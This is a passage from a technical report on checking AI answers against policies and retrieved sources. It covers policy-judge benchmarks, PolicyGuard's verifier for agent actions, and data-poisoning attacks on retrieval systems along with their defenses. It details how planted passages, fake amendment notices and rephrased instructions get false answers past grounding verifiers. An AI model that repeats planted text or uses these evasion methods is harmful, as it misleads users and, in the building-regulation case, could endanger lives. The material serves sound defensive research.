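| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

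The scoring is stricter than an operator needs. A typical conversation breaks about six rules, and a model that finds five of them scores zero, even though finding one would be enough to block the answer. But the steep drop in scores from the first policy to the third suggests that models apply plain rules much better than rules that depend on one another. More reasoning helped mainly with the two harder policies. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also found that guards that reasoned before answering did 3–4% better on custom policies than guards that didn't.

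A guard can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting only the broken rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. In the rest, the model presumably flagged the content itself, much as some grounding verifiers pass true facts that the source doesn't contain. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator can easily run the deletion test by removing the discount rule, resubmitting the answer about the dealer memo and checking whether it passes.

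*SingGuard* trains the second model on the same text under different policies and recomputes the label for each policy, so the model cannot rely on memorised categories to predict the label.

### One combined prompt or separate checks?

An operator can put every rule in one prompt or ask about each rule separately. In the *SafePyramid* results, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better with separate questions when rules had exceptions. GPT-5.5 also improved on the policy with exceptions but got slightly worse on independent rules. Part of the gain came from the set-up, because the single-rule prompts contained the relevant parts of the policy, already organised for the model. In practice, a person or software has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

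Hoover and colleagues also had GPT-4o label their training conversations one rule at a time, reasoning that general models are best at judging single rules. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, either against a whole list of criteria or against one criterion per call. The choice didn't change their main findings. Most of those criteria concerned quality, and few would have had exceptions that interact, which may be why splitting them mattered less.

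None of these experiments combined a grounding check with a policy check, so the evidence on whether to combine them is indirect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that longer, more detailed prompts made judges stricter. A measure of leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy hardly changed. Adding two pages of policy to a grounding prompt could therefore change the grounding verdicts. The model might also mistake policy text for evidence, or overlook a policy violation because the claim is grounded. Separate checks seem the better default. The same model can run both, and the operator can measure each check's error rate separately.

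### PolicyGuard

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, studied agents that act for customers, for example by booking or cancelling flights. Their verifier intervenes only when the agent is about to change a record, and looking something up needs no approval. Before each change, the verifier reads:

- the proposed action and its details
- the company's written policy
- a checklist for that type of action, which a language model wrote from the policy in advance
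- the conversation with the customer, including the results of earlier look-ups.

The second model marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it tells the agent what is missing in one to three sentences. For example, if the agent tries to book a flight without having offered travel insurance, the second model tells it to make the offer first.

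The verifier is prompted to trust only values returned by a tool, not values claimed by the customer. A customer's statement that a supervisor approved a refund therefore doesn't count as evidence of approval. The customer's words still count for things only the customer can supply, such as consent to a booking.

The main test had 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. The agent was supposed to refuse a forbidden request in 24 of them and make a permitted change in the other 26. An agent got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all four attempts. The verifier was always the same model as the agent.

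| Agent | All 50 tasks, without → with verifier | Refusals (24) | Permitted changes (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 → 29 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 39 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 → 30 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

Of the 15 extra successes, 13 are refusals. The verifier made the agents follow the policy more reliably, and it didn't measurably help or hurt them in completing legitimate requests. The lack of measurable harm matters because a stricter guard can easily block good actions. ToolGuard, a rival system that uses ordinary code and has access only to the action's details, cut Sonnet's total from 36 to 29. There is little evidence that PolicyGuard helps outside the airline tasks. On 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 gained one task in each.

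When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending actions with the same policy and checklist, its total rose from 23 to 25, compared with 29 for the separate verifier. A separate call to the same model apparently helped here, whereas Song found little benefit from a fresh session, but both comparisons are small.

Most of the verifier's value came from reading the conversation. In a version without the checklist, GPT-5.4 made the permitted change successfully in 26% of attempts. With the dialogue removed from the verifier's input, it succeeded in none of 104 attempts, because the verifier could not check whether the customer had agreed. Of the 43 requirements Kang and colleagues count in the airline's policy, 29 depend on the dialogue or on an earlier look-up. PolicyGuard also kept most of its advantage over an unguarded agent when the researchers added false claims of approval to the conversation or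 the tool results.

PolicyGuard's main limitation for a document assistant is that it checks only an agent's actions, not its promises. An agent that promises a refund without issuing it doesn't trigger the verifier, and the Air Canada case began with a promise. An assistant that only answers questions changes no records, so it would never trigger the verifier, and its operator would have to run the check on every reply.

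### What makes policy verdicts hard

Some rules are too vague to settle every case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) recalls a standard problem from law, which is whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. Similarly, the espresso-machine maker's rule doesn't settle whether the 20% discount is still internal if a dealer advertises it in its window. A verifier will still return a verdict, and the verdict won't show that the rule left the question open.

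*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested how much verdicts depend on a policy's wording. Between 53% and 72% of the changed verdicts, depending on the model, involved ambiguous cases or rewordings that weren't quite equivalent. But 18% to 43% were on clear cases. In one, moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. Clearer drafting should therefore help with many inconsistent verdicts, but not all.

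**Exceptions** were the largest source of errors for most models on *SafePyramid*'s second policy. The models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled it, without checking the rest of the conversation. Suppose the maker's assistant may discuss the dealer discount only if the customer already has a written offer. A customer who writes "I've heard dealers make offers" hasn't met that condition, but a verifier that matches words may apply the exception anyway. PolicyGuard sometimes made the opposite error, treating a condition as unmet when the customer had met it. With Gemini as the verifier, it blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of a plain "yes".

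When two rules conflict, the verifier needs to know which one to follow. The airline checklist in the PolicyGuard study allowed some passengers three free bags where the policy allowed four. The prompt named the policy as the authority, but the study notes that this doesn't guarantee the verifier will follow it. A rule can also conflict with the grounding check. One rule in DynaBench requires the phrase "leader in innovation" whenever the assistant discusses the company. If no passage supports that description, no answer that discusses the company can pass both the policy check and the grounding check. The operator has to settle this in advance, for instance by exempting fixed marketing phrases from the grounding check.

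A verifier that reads only the policy and the answer can't determine whether a 20% discount is internal or public. It needs the source memo, or at least a label showing that the text came from a staff document. Kang and colleagues prove that if the same action is allowed after one conversation and forbidden after another, a guard that checks only the action must be wrong in one of the two cases, however capable it is.

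Even with the full conversation, the researchers' verifier sometimes relied on the agent's statements instead of records. In one case, the agent said that a gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the payment, but the booking system rejected it because the card's balance was too low. The researchers suggest requiring the verifier to cite a tool result for each such fact, or giving it a restricted look-up tool of its own.

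## Why can an answer taken from a poisoned source pass the check?

If someone plants a false statement in the retrieved context and the generator repeats it, a grounding verifier will normally pass the answer. The verifier is working as designed, because it checks only whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and one of them does.

### A fourth passage

In the warranty example, the false forum post joins the three genuine passages:

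- Passage 4, from the customer forum: "The maker has extended the warranty on this machine to five years."

The customer asks how long the warranty lasts, and the generator writes, "Your machine has a five-year warranty." The argument that this answer will pass has three steps:

1. The verdict depends only on the answer and the retrieved context.
2. Passage 4 states the claim in the answer, so the context supports it.
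3. A perfect grounding verifier passes every claim that the context supports, including this one.

The first step is an assumption about the verifier's design, but common verifier prompts fit it. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) supplies the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, and defines the score as a measure of grounding in the evidence, not factual correctness. The prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) supplies only a document and a claim. Neither prompt includes an instruction to check whether the text comes from a reliable source.

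Here are invented scores for two claims, using the rule from *MiniCheck* that a claim's score is the highest it gets from any passage.

| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The warranty lasts five years | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both claims pass, although they can't both be true. Without passage 4, the five-year claim would have scored 0.02. If D* is a planted passage, the new score of a claim c is

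s_new(c) = max( s_old(c), M(D*, c) ) ≥ s_old(c)

Under this rule, an extra passage can raise a claim's score but never lower it, so one planted passage is enough to get a claim past the check, however many genuine passages disagree with it.

A more accurate verifier wouldn't help. Imagine that the maker really did extend the warranty last week but hasn't updated its website, and that a customer posted the news on the forum. The four passages and the answer would be identical to those in the poisoned case, so the verifier would return the same verdict. The answer is true in one case and false in the other, and nothing in the verifier's input distinguishes them. (Kang and colleagues' proof about guards that check only an action has the same form.)

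A more accurate verifier may even help the attacker. Verifiers wrongly flag some claims that their sources support, and this might block a planted claim by luck. A verifier that makes fewer of these mistakes will pass more planted claims. Planted claims may also pass more often than average, because verifiers tend to favor answers that reuse the wording of their sources, and a generator can easily copy a short, plain falsehood.

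### When the argument fails

A grounding verifier can still catch some answers influenced by planted text. The simplest case is an answer that makes a claim found in none of the sources. If one passage gives the warranty as "two years" and another as "five years", a generator might combine them into "Your warranty lasts two years, or five if you register the machine." The verifier should flag this answer, but only because the generator added a registration condition that no passage mentions.

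The verifier may also catch an answer that **follows a planted instruction**. Suppose the forum post tells AI assistants to send customers to a certain website to activate their warranty, and the generator writes, "You must activate your warranty on this website." A strict verifier could reject this claim because the post gives an order but never states that warranties need activating. The attacker can avoid this by writing the order as a fact: "Customers activate their warranty on this website." Similarly, the checker in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) caught planted instructions but almost always missed facts that someone had altered within a document.

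A verifier that reads planted text may be vulnerable to it, although Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *ActGuard* that their verifiers remained stable when planted text contained instructions to ignore their rules.

The third exception is a verifier that **weighs conflicting passages** instead of stopping at the best match. If any contradiction blocks a claim, passage 1 blocks the five-year answer. But passage 4 also blocks the correct two-year answer, because the rule doesn't identify which passage is wrong. A single forum post could then stop the assistant from answering any question about the warranty's length. The rule also works only if the retriever returns a genuine passage that addresses the point and the planted text openly contradicts it. An attacker can avoid an open contradiction by writing, "The two-year warranty became a five-year warranty on 1 March."

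Peisakhovsky and colleagues' experiment suggests that a verifier might also reject a planted falsehood because it learned the correct fact in training. For example, it might reject the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid even when a passage supports it. This protection is accidental and is weakest for the facts that companies use retrieval to supply, such as their current warranty terms.

### Support scores can improve as the sources get worse

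The argument also depends on the generator repeating what the attacker planted. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often false passages change the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model received three passages per question and instructions to answer only from them. Software altered some passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation.

| Passages altered | Previously correct answers that became wrong | Answers that repeated an altered detail |
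|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% |

The first column rises steadily, but many of the answers it counts are refusals. With three altered passages, the model gave no definite answer in 62.9% of cases, which probably explains why it repeated fewer false details than with two. The test covers only 37 different questions, so the percentages are rough.

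Two control tests help explain why the model followed the passages. With no passages and permission to use what it had learned in training, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to use only the context, it answered none of the questions in 147 runs. The instruction had kept it from using facts it had learned in training. Operators give this instruction to keep answers grounded, but it also removes one of the few defenses a generator has against a false passage.

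An earlier version of the study used a simple support measure that flagged an answer if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages. As the planned corruption increased, the share of flagged answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, so the system seemed to become more faithful under attack. Fasolino later withdrew that finding. The measure compared answers with the corrupted passages, so copying a planted detail counted as support. It also counted every refusal as supported, and refusals became more common. With refusals excluded, the share still fell, from 33.1% to 25.4%. A real verifier is more sophisticated than a word count, but it compares the answer with the same corrupted text.

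### A test on building regulations

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), tests an entailment check and two other defenses much more fully. The hypotheses and pass marks were registered before the first attack.

The test system was LightRAG, an open-source program for retrieval-augmented generation. While indexing documents, it uses a language model to extract a graph of the things mentioned in them and the relations between those things, with a short description of each thing and relation. The generator later reads both the original passages and these descriptions. The documents were UK government guidance on building standards, and the 150 test questions were about rules such as the minimum width of an escape stair. For 93 of the questions, a wrong answer could endanger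 lives.

The attacker could add documents but couldn't change the existing ones or the software. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct values, and wasn't a refusal. The attacker planted five passages for each question that repeated the question and stated a false value, and these succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. Passages that targeted the graph by claiming that a rule applied in a different situation succeeded on 22. The attacker also fabricated amendment notices and rewrote passages to evade particular defenses.

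The thesis tested three layers of defense:

- A **provenance filter** ranks passages before the generator reads them. It favors those from files on an approved list, whose contents match a stored digital fingerprint.
- A **graph check** compares figures in the graph with a table of official values and removes relations that conflict with them.
- An **entailment check** compares every sentence of the finished answer with the evidence it cites. If the evidence doesn't entail a sentence, or if any of it contradicts the sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

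The entailment check, which uses a small classifier, is a verifier in this report's sense. The other two layers run before the answer is generated.

The main experiment used the graph attack to poison 72 questions and left 78 clean. It ran every combination of layers three times. In the column for correct answers to poisoned questions, refusals count as wrong.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
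|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Entailment check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance + graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance + entailment | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph + entailment | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

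(The clean accuracy for all three layers is calculated from the effects that the thesis reports for each layer.)

The entailment check cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it did so by refusing most questions, and clean accuracy fell by 74 points. The provenance filter reduced attack success further without refusing any questions. Its apparent gain in clean accuracy was only two questions out of 78, which could easily be chance.

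To meet the registered pass mark, a defended combination had to reduce attack success to 10% or to half the undefended rate, whichever was lower. Six of the seven combinations met it, but all four that included the entailment check did so mainly by refusing to answer. The attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

The benefits of the layers were not additive. Adding the entailment check to the provenance filter stopped the last few successful attacks, but correct answers to poisoned questions fell from 85.6% to 19.4%. The filter had already removed the planted passages, so the check mostly withheld good answers. The graph check made no measurable difference. This was partly because its table covered only about half of the questions, and because the planted text disputed official figures less than it disputed which rule applied.

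### Why the entailment check refused so much

LightRAG's citations name a file, not a passage. The official collection consisted of two large files, which the system had divided into 850 chunks. The check therefore compared each sentence of an answer with many unrelated chunks, and it withheld almost everything that the text didn't support nearly word for word. If any sentence was unconfirmed, it withheld the whole answer. Clean questions were affected almost as much as poisoned ones, because the check had trouble confirming sentences in both cases.

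In the registered runs, every refusal followed a neutral verdict. The check never returned a contradiction, nor did it return its separate label for evidence that partly supports and partly contradicts a sentence. This matters for the exception about conflicting passages, because the check was designed to detect conflicts but detected none. One possible reason is that the planted passages changed the scope of a rule and didn't always dispute its wording directly.

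When the entailment check was used alone, only one in six of the answers it released to poisoned questions was correct, compared with 42.1% for the undefended system. It released 60 such answers across all three runs. Ten were correct, ten were successful attacks, and the rest were partly right or wrong in other ways. The sample is small and includes many repeats, but the result fits the argument that a false answer copied from a planted passage has clear support.

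Citing whole files may have made this worse. Each planted passage entered the system as a separate short document, so the check compared an answer that cited one with a short, closely matching text. A correct answer, by contrast, cited a file of several hundred chunks. If answers cited single passages instead, the check would probably reject far fewer correct answers, but the change wouldn't help it reject answers taken from planted passages.

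A refusal also doesn't show that the system rejected the planted text. In Fasolino's experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered detail also included a statement that the information was insufficient. A user could still believe the false detail after reading such an answer.

### The check was surer of the wrong answers

An operator might hope to handle this by accepting answers when the verifier's confidence is high and sending the others to a person. The thesis tested whether confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

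Without the provenance filter, the AUROC was 0.21, meaning that in about four out of five pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the check gave the wrong answer a higher confidence score. Of the 115 wrong answers that passed, 110 cited a planted passage. The average confidence score for those answers was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for correct answers, so a stricter threshold would tend to remove correct answers first.

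Among passed answers that cited no planted passage, the check's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was true, with an AUROC of 0.81. The check measured how well the cited text supported an answer, whether or not that text was planted. Supported answers are usually true when the documents are sound, but the attacker had written passages that supported false answers. With the provenance filter in use, the AUROC was 0.58, only a little better than chance.

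The generator's confidence ratings were no better at identifying wrong answers. In a separate run with the text attack, the generator rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 134 answers to the 75 targeted questions, but only 11.9% of those answers were correct.

Tone didn't reveal the problem either. In another comparison, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of answers that stated a firm requirement with words such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, found a stronger effect with GPT-4o, an older model. On a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), its wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher when all three passages were false than when all three were genuine. The size of this effect is uncertain because the ratings were made by hand and many of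 the wrong answers based on genuine passages were probably admissions that the passages didn't settle the question. Still, a reader who trusts firm wording could be misled in either study.

### What the provenance filter did and didn't stop

The provenance filter worked without judging whether any passage was true. It ranked each passage c for a question q by

S(c) = α · relevance(c, q) + β · trust(c) − γ · outlier(c)

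where α, β and γ are fixed weights. The trust score was 2 for a passage from an approved and unaltered file, and −1 for one that the system couldn't trace to the list. The outlier term penalized near-duplicates and passages that only one search method had found. In one defended run, about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question were among the candidates. Not one of the 2,876 chunks that reached the generator came from a planted document.

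Under this design, every official passage had the same trust score, so the score couldn't change their order. This explains why the filter did so little harm on clean questions. In a separate registered test on clean documents, the filter left accuracy unchanged and narrowly met the limit for acceptable loss. A variant that searched the graph differently when calculating the outlier term lost 32 points, so the rest of the formula could still do harm even though the trust score didn't.

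With the filter alone, five of 216 attacks still succeeded. The filter blocked the planted documents but not the graph descriptions that LightRAG had written from them during indexing. These descriptions sometimes merged several sources and didn't record which document each statement came from. In the thesis, everything the generator received was captured three times for each of two questions. The planted claim appeared in the descriptions all six times and never in the passages.

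A filter of this kind would also be expected to block genuine documents that nobody has approved yet. The thesis reports a test of this, using 20 questions that depended on a real 2026 amendment. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment in the collection, 16 with it in the collection and on the approved list, and 17 with it in the collection but not on the list.

The filter appeared to have no downside, but only because it let some unapproved text through. The amendment's distinctive wording reached the generator through the graph descriptions on 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher could trace it. Blocking this route too would have stopped more of the poison and probably more of the genuine amendment. The thesis recommends controlling which documents enter the collection before indexing, so that unapproved text never gets into the descriptions.

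### The fake amendment notices

The fabricated amendment notices are harder to catch than a plain false value. In each of the thesis's three cases, a planted notice described a fake 2026 amendment to an official figure. One amendment raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm. Another lowered the required height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm, which would make a building less safe.

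All 18 answers repeated the fabricated figure and said it had replaced the original. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the figure in the 2019 edition, then added that the 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The automatic scoring found the true value in the answers and marked ten of them correct and eight partly correct. It counted none as a successful attack, although a builder who followed the answers would use the false figures.

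A grounding verifier would have a similar difficulty. The official document supports the claim about the 2019 edition, and the planted notice supports the claim about the amendment. Because a rule can change, the two claims don't contradict each other, and a verifier that looks for conflicts could pass the whole answer. It would have to check whether the amendment exists, which means assessing the notice itself.

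Real amendments can cause similar confusion without an attacker. In one of five test questions on two larger collections that contained such amendments, the system presented a rule as current when it hadn't yet come into force.

### How far the thesis's results apply

The thesis tested one system, one official collection in one language, one answering model and one entailment checker. The author both wrote the questions and analyzed the results. The main defense experiment used only the graph attack, so it doesn't show how the layers would perform against the more successful text attack.

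The very high refusal rate, seven questions in ten, is probably specific to this checker and its file-level citations, since other verifiers kept most supported claims in the benchmark results. The finding that planted passages made wrong answers look well supported is more likely to apply to other checkers. It follows from comparing an answer with poisoned text, though the exact AUROC may differ from one checker to another.

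The experiment also couldn't show how well the entailment check resists passages written to fool it. One set of planted passages put each false conclusion next to a sentence that supported it. With only the entailment check in use, 17 of 213 answers from this set were not refused, compared with 5 for the ordinary planted passages. But the number was similar, 18, for a set written to evade the provenance filter, which was switched off. The check refused about 98% of the ordinary poisoned answers in that run, so too few got through for a useful comparison.

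### Planted permissions

A similar problem appears when the output is a set of access rules. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns an organization's written policy into formal permissions, such as which staff may edit which records. A verifier then compares the permissions with the policy text.

The verifier detected 915 of the 918 errors that the researchers deliberately introduced into the extracted rules, including every permission added without a source sentence. It had missed this last type of error until the researchers required each permission to name the sentence it came from.

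The same requirement gives no protection if the attacker supplies the sentence. The researchers inserted 24 malicious sentences into the policy of a conference-management system. Some openly granted a permission, some did so indirectly, and others contained instructions to the model. The system extracted the attacker's intended permission from 16 of the 24 sentences, and 19 produced a well-formed rule. The verifier accepts these rules by design because each one matches a sentence in the document.

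An unauthorized permission was therefore easy to catch if it had no source sentence, but it passed if someone had planted one. Unlike a false warranty answer, a false permission may be enforced by software without anyone reading it. Habib and colleagues recommend checking the document's origin and integrity before extraction, or having an expert review each permission beside its source sentence. The expert can ask whether the organization meant to grant the permission, which no one can tell from the sentence alone.

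## What can reveal that a poisoned source shaped the answer?

A grounding verifier compares the answer with the same passages that may have corrupted it, so evidence of poisoning has to come from elsewhere. It can come from a second document collection, each document's history, disagreement between passages, or a change in the answer when a passage is missing. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

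### Suspicion, influence and harm

A passage is suspicious if its wording, its origin or its disagreement with other passages suggests that someone may have planted it. It influenced the answer if the answer would have been different without it. The influence was harmful if it made the answer worse, usually by making it false. In the warranty example, these can come apart:

| Case | Suspicious? | Influenced the answer? | Harmful? |
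|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post claims five years, but the generator ignores it and answers "two years" | Yes | No | No |
| The official terms page is the only passage that gives the length, and the generator repeats it | No | Yes | No |
| A forum post correctly reports last week's extension to five years, and the generator repeats it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employee secretly changes "two" to "three" on the official terms page, and the generator repeats it | No | Yes | Yes |
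| A forum post falsely claims five years, and the generator repeats it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When retrieval works as intended and only one passage answers the question, that passage determines the answer. A passage's decisive influence is therefore not evidence that it was poisoned. Harm is harder to establish than influence because it requires knowing the right answer, which poisoned passages can't be relied on to provide.

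*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that models can detect a contradiction between passages and still act on the planted claim.

Studies often use the same name for different results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of ways to protect retrieval systems. Sixty-one reported an attack success rate or a similar measure, but a low rate could mean either that a planted instruction had failed or that an outsider had failed to extract personal data.

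Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their method improved protection. Nearly all the researchers tested their own defenses against attacks they ran themselves, and only 11 studies let the attacker adapt over several queries. One detector missed up to about 96% of planted documents when the attacker had inside knowledge of the system. The very low attack rates in the rest of this section therefore apply to the attacks the researchers tried, and a determined attacker might do better.

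### Checking against a separate trusted collection

In the most direct check, software compares each claim in the answer with a second collection that the attacker can't change, even with write access to the generator's collection. Suppose the espresso-machine maker's legal department keeps its own copy of the current terms. The five-year claim contradicts that copy, so the system can flag the answer.

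This check is relevant to harm because it compares the answer with something the attacker couldn't alter. It doesn't identify which passage was responsible, and a five-year claim the generator had invented would also fail it.

The main problem is that the second collection will probably cover only the most important facts, such as prices and warranty terms, so claims about anything else go unchecked. If it covered everything, the generator could use it instead.

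Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, tested a similar case using US tax guidance, where an insider changes a figure in a genuine document. Many defenses compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, but such a change barely alters them. When Patil raised a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the similarity between the old and new passages was 0.9998 out of 1.

RAGShield therefore compares the figures directly:

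1. Pattern-matching rules find the dollar amounts and percentages in a passage.
2. More rules link each figure to the thing it describes, such as the standard deduction for single filers.
3. The software looks up the same item in a registry of figures taken from other sources.
4. It calculates the share of those sources that agree. The figure counts as verified if more than 80% agree, suspicious if none do, and disputed otherwise.

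If the registry has only one other source for an item, a mismatch makes the figure suspicious and a match leaves it unverified.

The main test used 2,742 passages from five publications by the US tax authority. RAGShield caught all 430 altered figures, while a defense based on embeddings missed 82% of them. However, Patil built the registry from the same publications, so the test compared documents within one collection, not against a separate trusted one. Every altered figure also came from one of the 86 registry items, out of 199, that appeared in at least two passages. An altered figure for one of the other 113 might have had nothing to conflict with.

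The test for false alarms is also weak. RAGShield raised none on 100 encyclopedia passages, but those passages contained no government figures for it to check. When Patil tried to evade the system, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded, all because the altered figure was in a form that the extraction rules couldn't read.

RAGShield also has a calendar of when agencies normally announce new figures, and it flags changes at other times. This might catch some fake amendments like those in He's thesis, but not those timed to match a real announcement.

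### Checking where each document came from

A provenance check verifies where a document came from, not what it claims. In the version Patil describes, the publisher signs each document with a secret key, which produces a code that depends on the document's exact contents. The retrieval system checks the code using the publisher's public key and rejects any document that is unsigned or has changed since it was signed. This would keep the false forum post out of the collection. Such a check can work well against outsiders, as the provenance filter in He's thesis did.

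Patil proves that checking signatures alone gives no protection against an insider who has a valid key. The insider changes a figure and signs the new version, and the system accepts the document because the signature is valid. An honest mistake by the legal department would get through in the same way. A signature establishes who vouched for a document and that its contents haven't changed since, but not that the contents are true. RAGShield's measured results come from comparing figures, not from checking signatures.

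### Comparing passages with each other and with the model's memory

If there is no trusted collection to consult, the system can look for conflicts among the passages it has. *TrustRAG*, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues, does this in two stages. An attacker who plants several passages for one question tends to produce similar ones, so the first stage converts the retrieved passages into embeddings, sorts them into two groups, and discards a group whose members are too alike in meaning and wording.

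In the second stage, the language model writes a passage on the question from memory. It then compares this passage with the remaining ones, groups those that agree, and discards any that conflict or are irrelevant. It answers from its own passage or the retrieved ones, whichever it rates as more reliable.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The poisoning level is the ratio of planted passages to genuine passages that the retriever should return. The voting method, from an earlier system called RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

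| Poisoning level | No defense | Voting | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one planted passage) | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |

Voting becomes less reliable as the number of planted passages grows, because they determine the result once they are the majority. Grouping similar passages does little against a single planted passage, which has no near-duplicates, but helps much more when there are several.

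Other defenses that rely on agreement also need most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that its three layers of checks cut attack success from 79% to 1% when the attacker didn't adapt to them. However, two of the layers recover the correct answer only when fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.

RAGShield has the same limit. With three sources for each figure, it detected 83% of manipulations when at most one source was false, but only 46% when all three were. It detected 87.5% when two were false, because the sources still disagreed, but the figure it flagged might have been the correct one.

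TrustRAG keeps working when most passages are false partly because the model can already answer many of the questions from memory. With no documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly. Memory doesn't explain all of it, since on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the model got 38% right from memory and 66% to 71% with TrustRAG under attack. But on RAMDocs, a set of conflicting documents where accuracy from memory was only 5.8%, TrustRAG reached only 39.6%, compared with 32.6% for the same system without a defense.

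*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more detailed comparison. A language model extracts each passage's main entities, purpose and relations, then judges whether the passage fits the question and agrees with the other passages and the model's internal knowledge. A filter that runs before this step needs ten human-verified documents per dataset. At the heaviest poisoning level, GPT-4o with this defense answered 83.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and the attack success rate was 2.4%. Without a defense, it answered 11.9% correctly, and the attack success rate was 81.8%.

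The comparison step seems to provide much of the protection against attacks. When Si and colleagues removed it from a system using a smaller model, attack success on HotpotQA rose from 8% to 56%. But accuracy fell only from 74% to 68%, so some answers must have counted as both correct and successful attacks, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

What the second model learned in training is a poor guide to private or recent facts, such as an espresso machine's warranty, and another company's model may well have the same gaps. The second model may even reject the correct page because it learned an old one-year warranty.

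### Removing one passage at a time

Another approach is to measure a passage's influence directly by removing it and generating the answer again. Here are invented results for the warranty question in three situations. Passages 4 and 5 are false forum posts that both claim the warranty lasts five years.

| Passage removed | Passages 1–3 only | With passage 4 | With passages 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
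| None | Two years | Five years | Five years |
| 1 (warranty terms) | No answer | Five years | Five years |
| 2 (claims page) | Two years | Five years | Five years |
| 3 (care guide) | Two years | Five years | Five years |
| 4 (false post) | – | Two years | Five years |
| 5 (second false post) | – | – | Five years |

In the middle column, the answer changes only when passage 4 is removed, so the test correctly flags the false post. In the column for the genuine passages, the same test flags the official terms page, because it is the only source for the warranty's length. With two false posts, removing any one passage doesn't change the answer, even though the two posts together determine it. The system would have to remove both at once to detect their effect.

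Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, turn this test into a filter. They recognise that a correct passage can be as influential as a false one, so they also measure uncertainty. Their argument is that removing a planted passage makes the model less uncertain, while removing a genuine one doesn't. For passage i, let s_i be the similarity between the embeddings of the original answer and the answer without that passage. Let ΔH_i be the fall in the model's uncertainty when the passage is removed. The score is

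A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH_i)

and the filter discards the passage with the highest score before generating the final answer.

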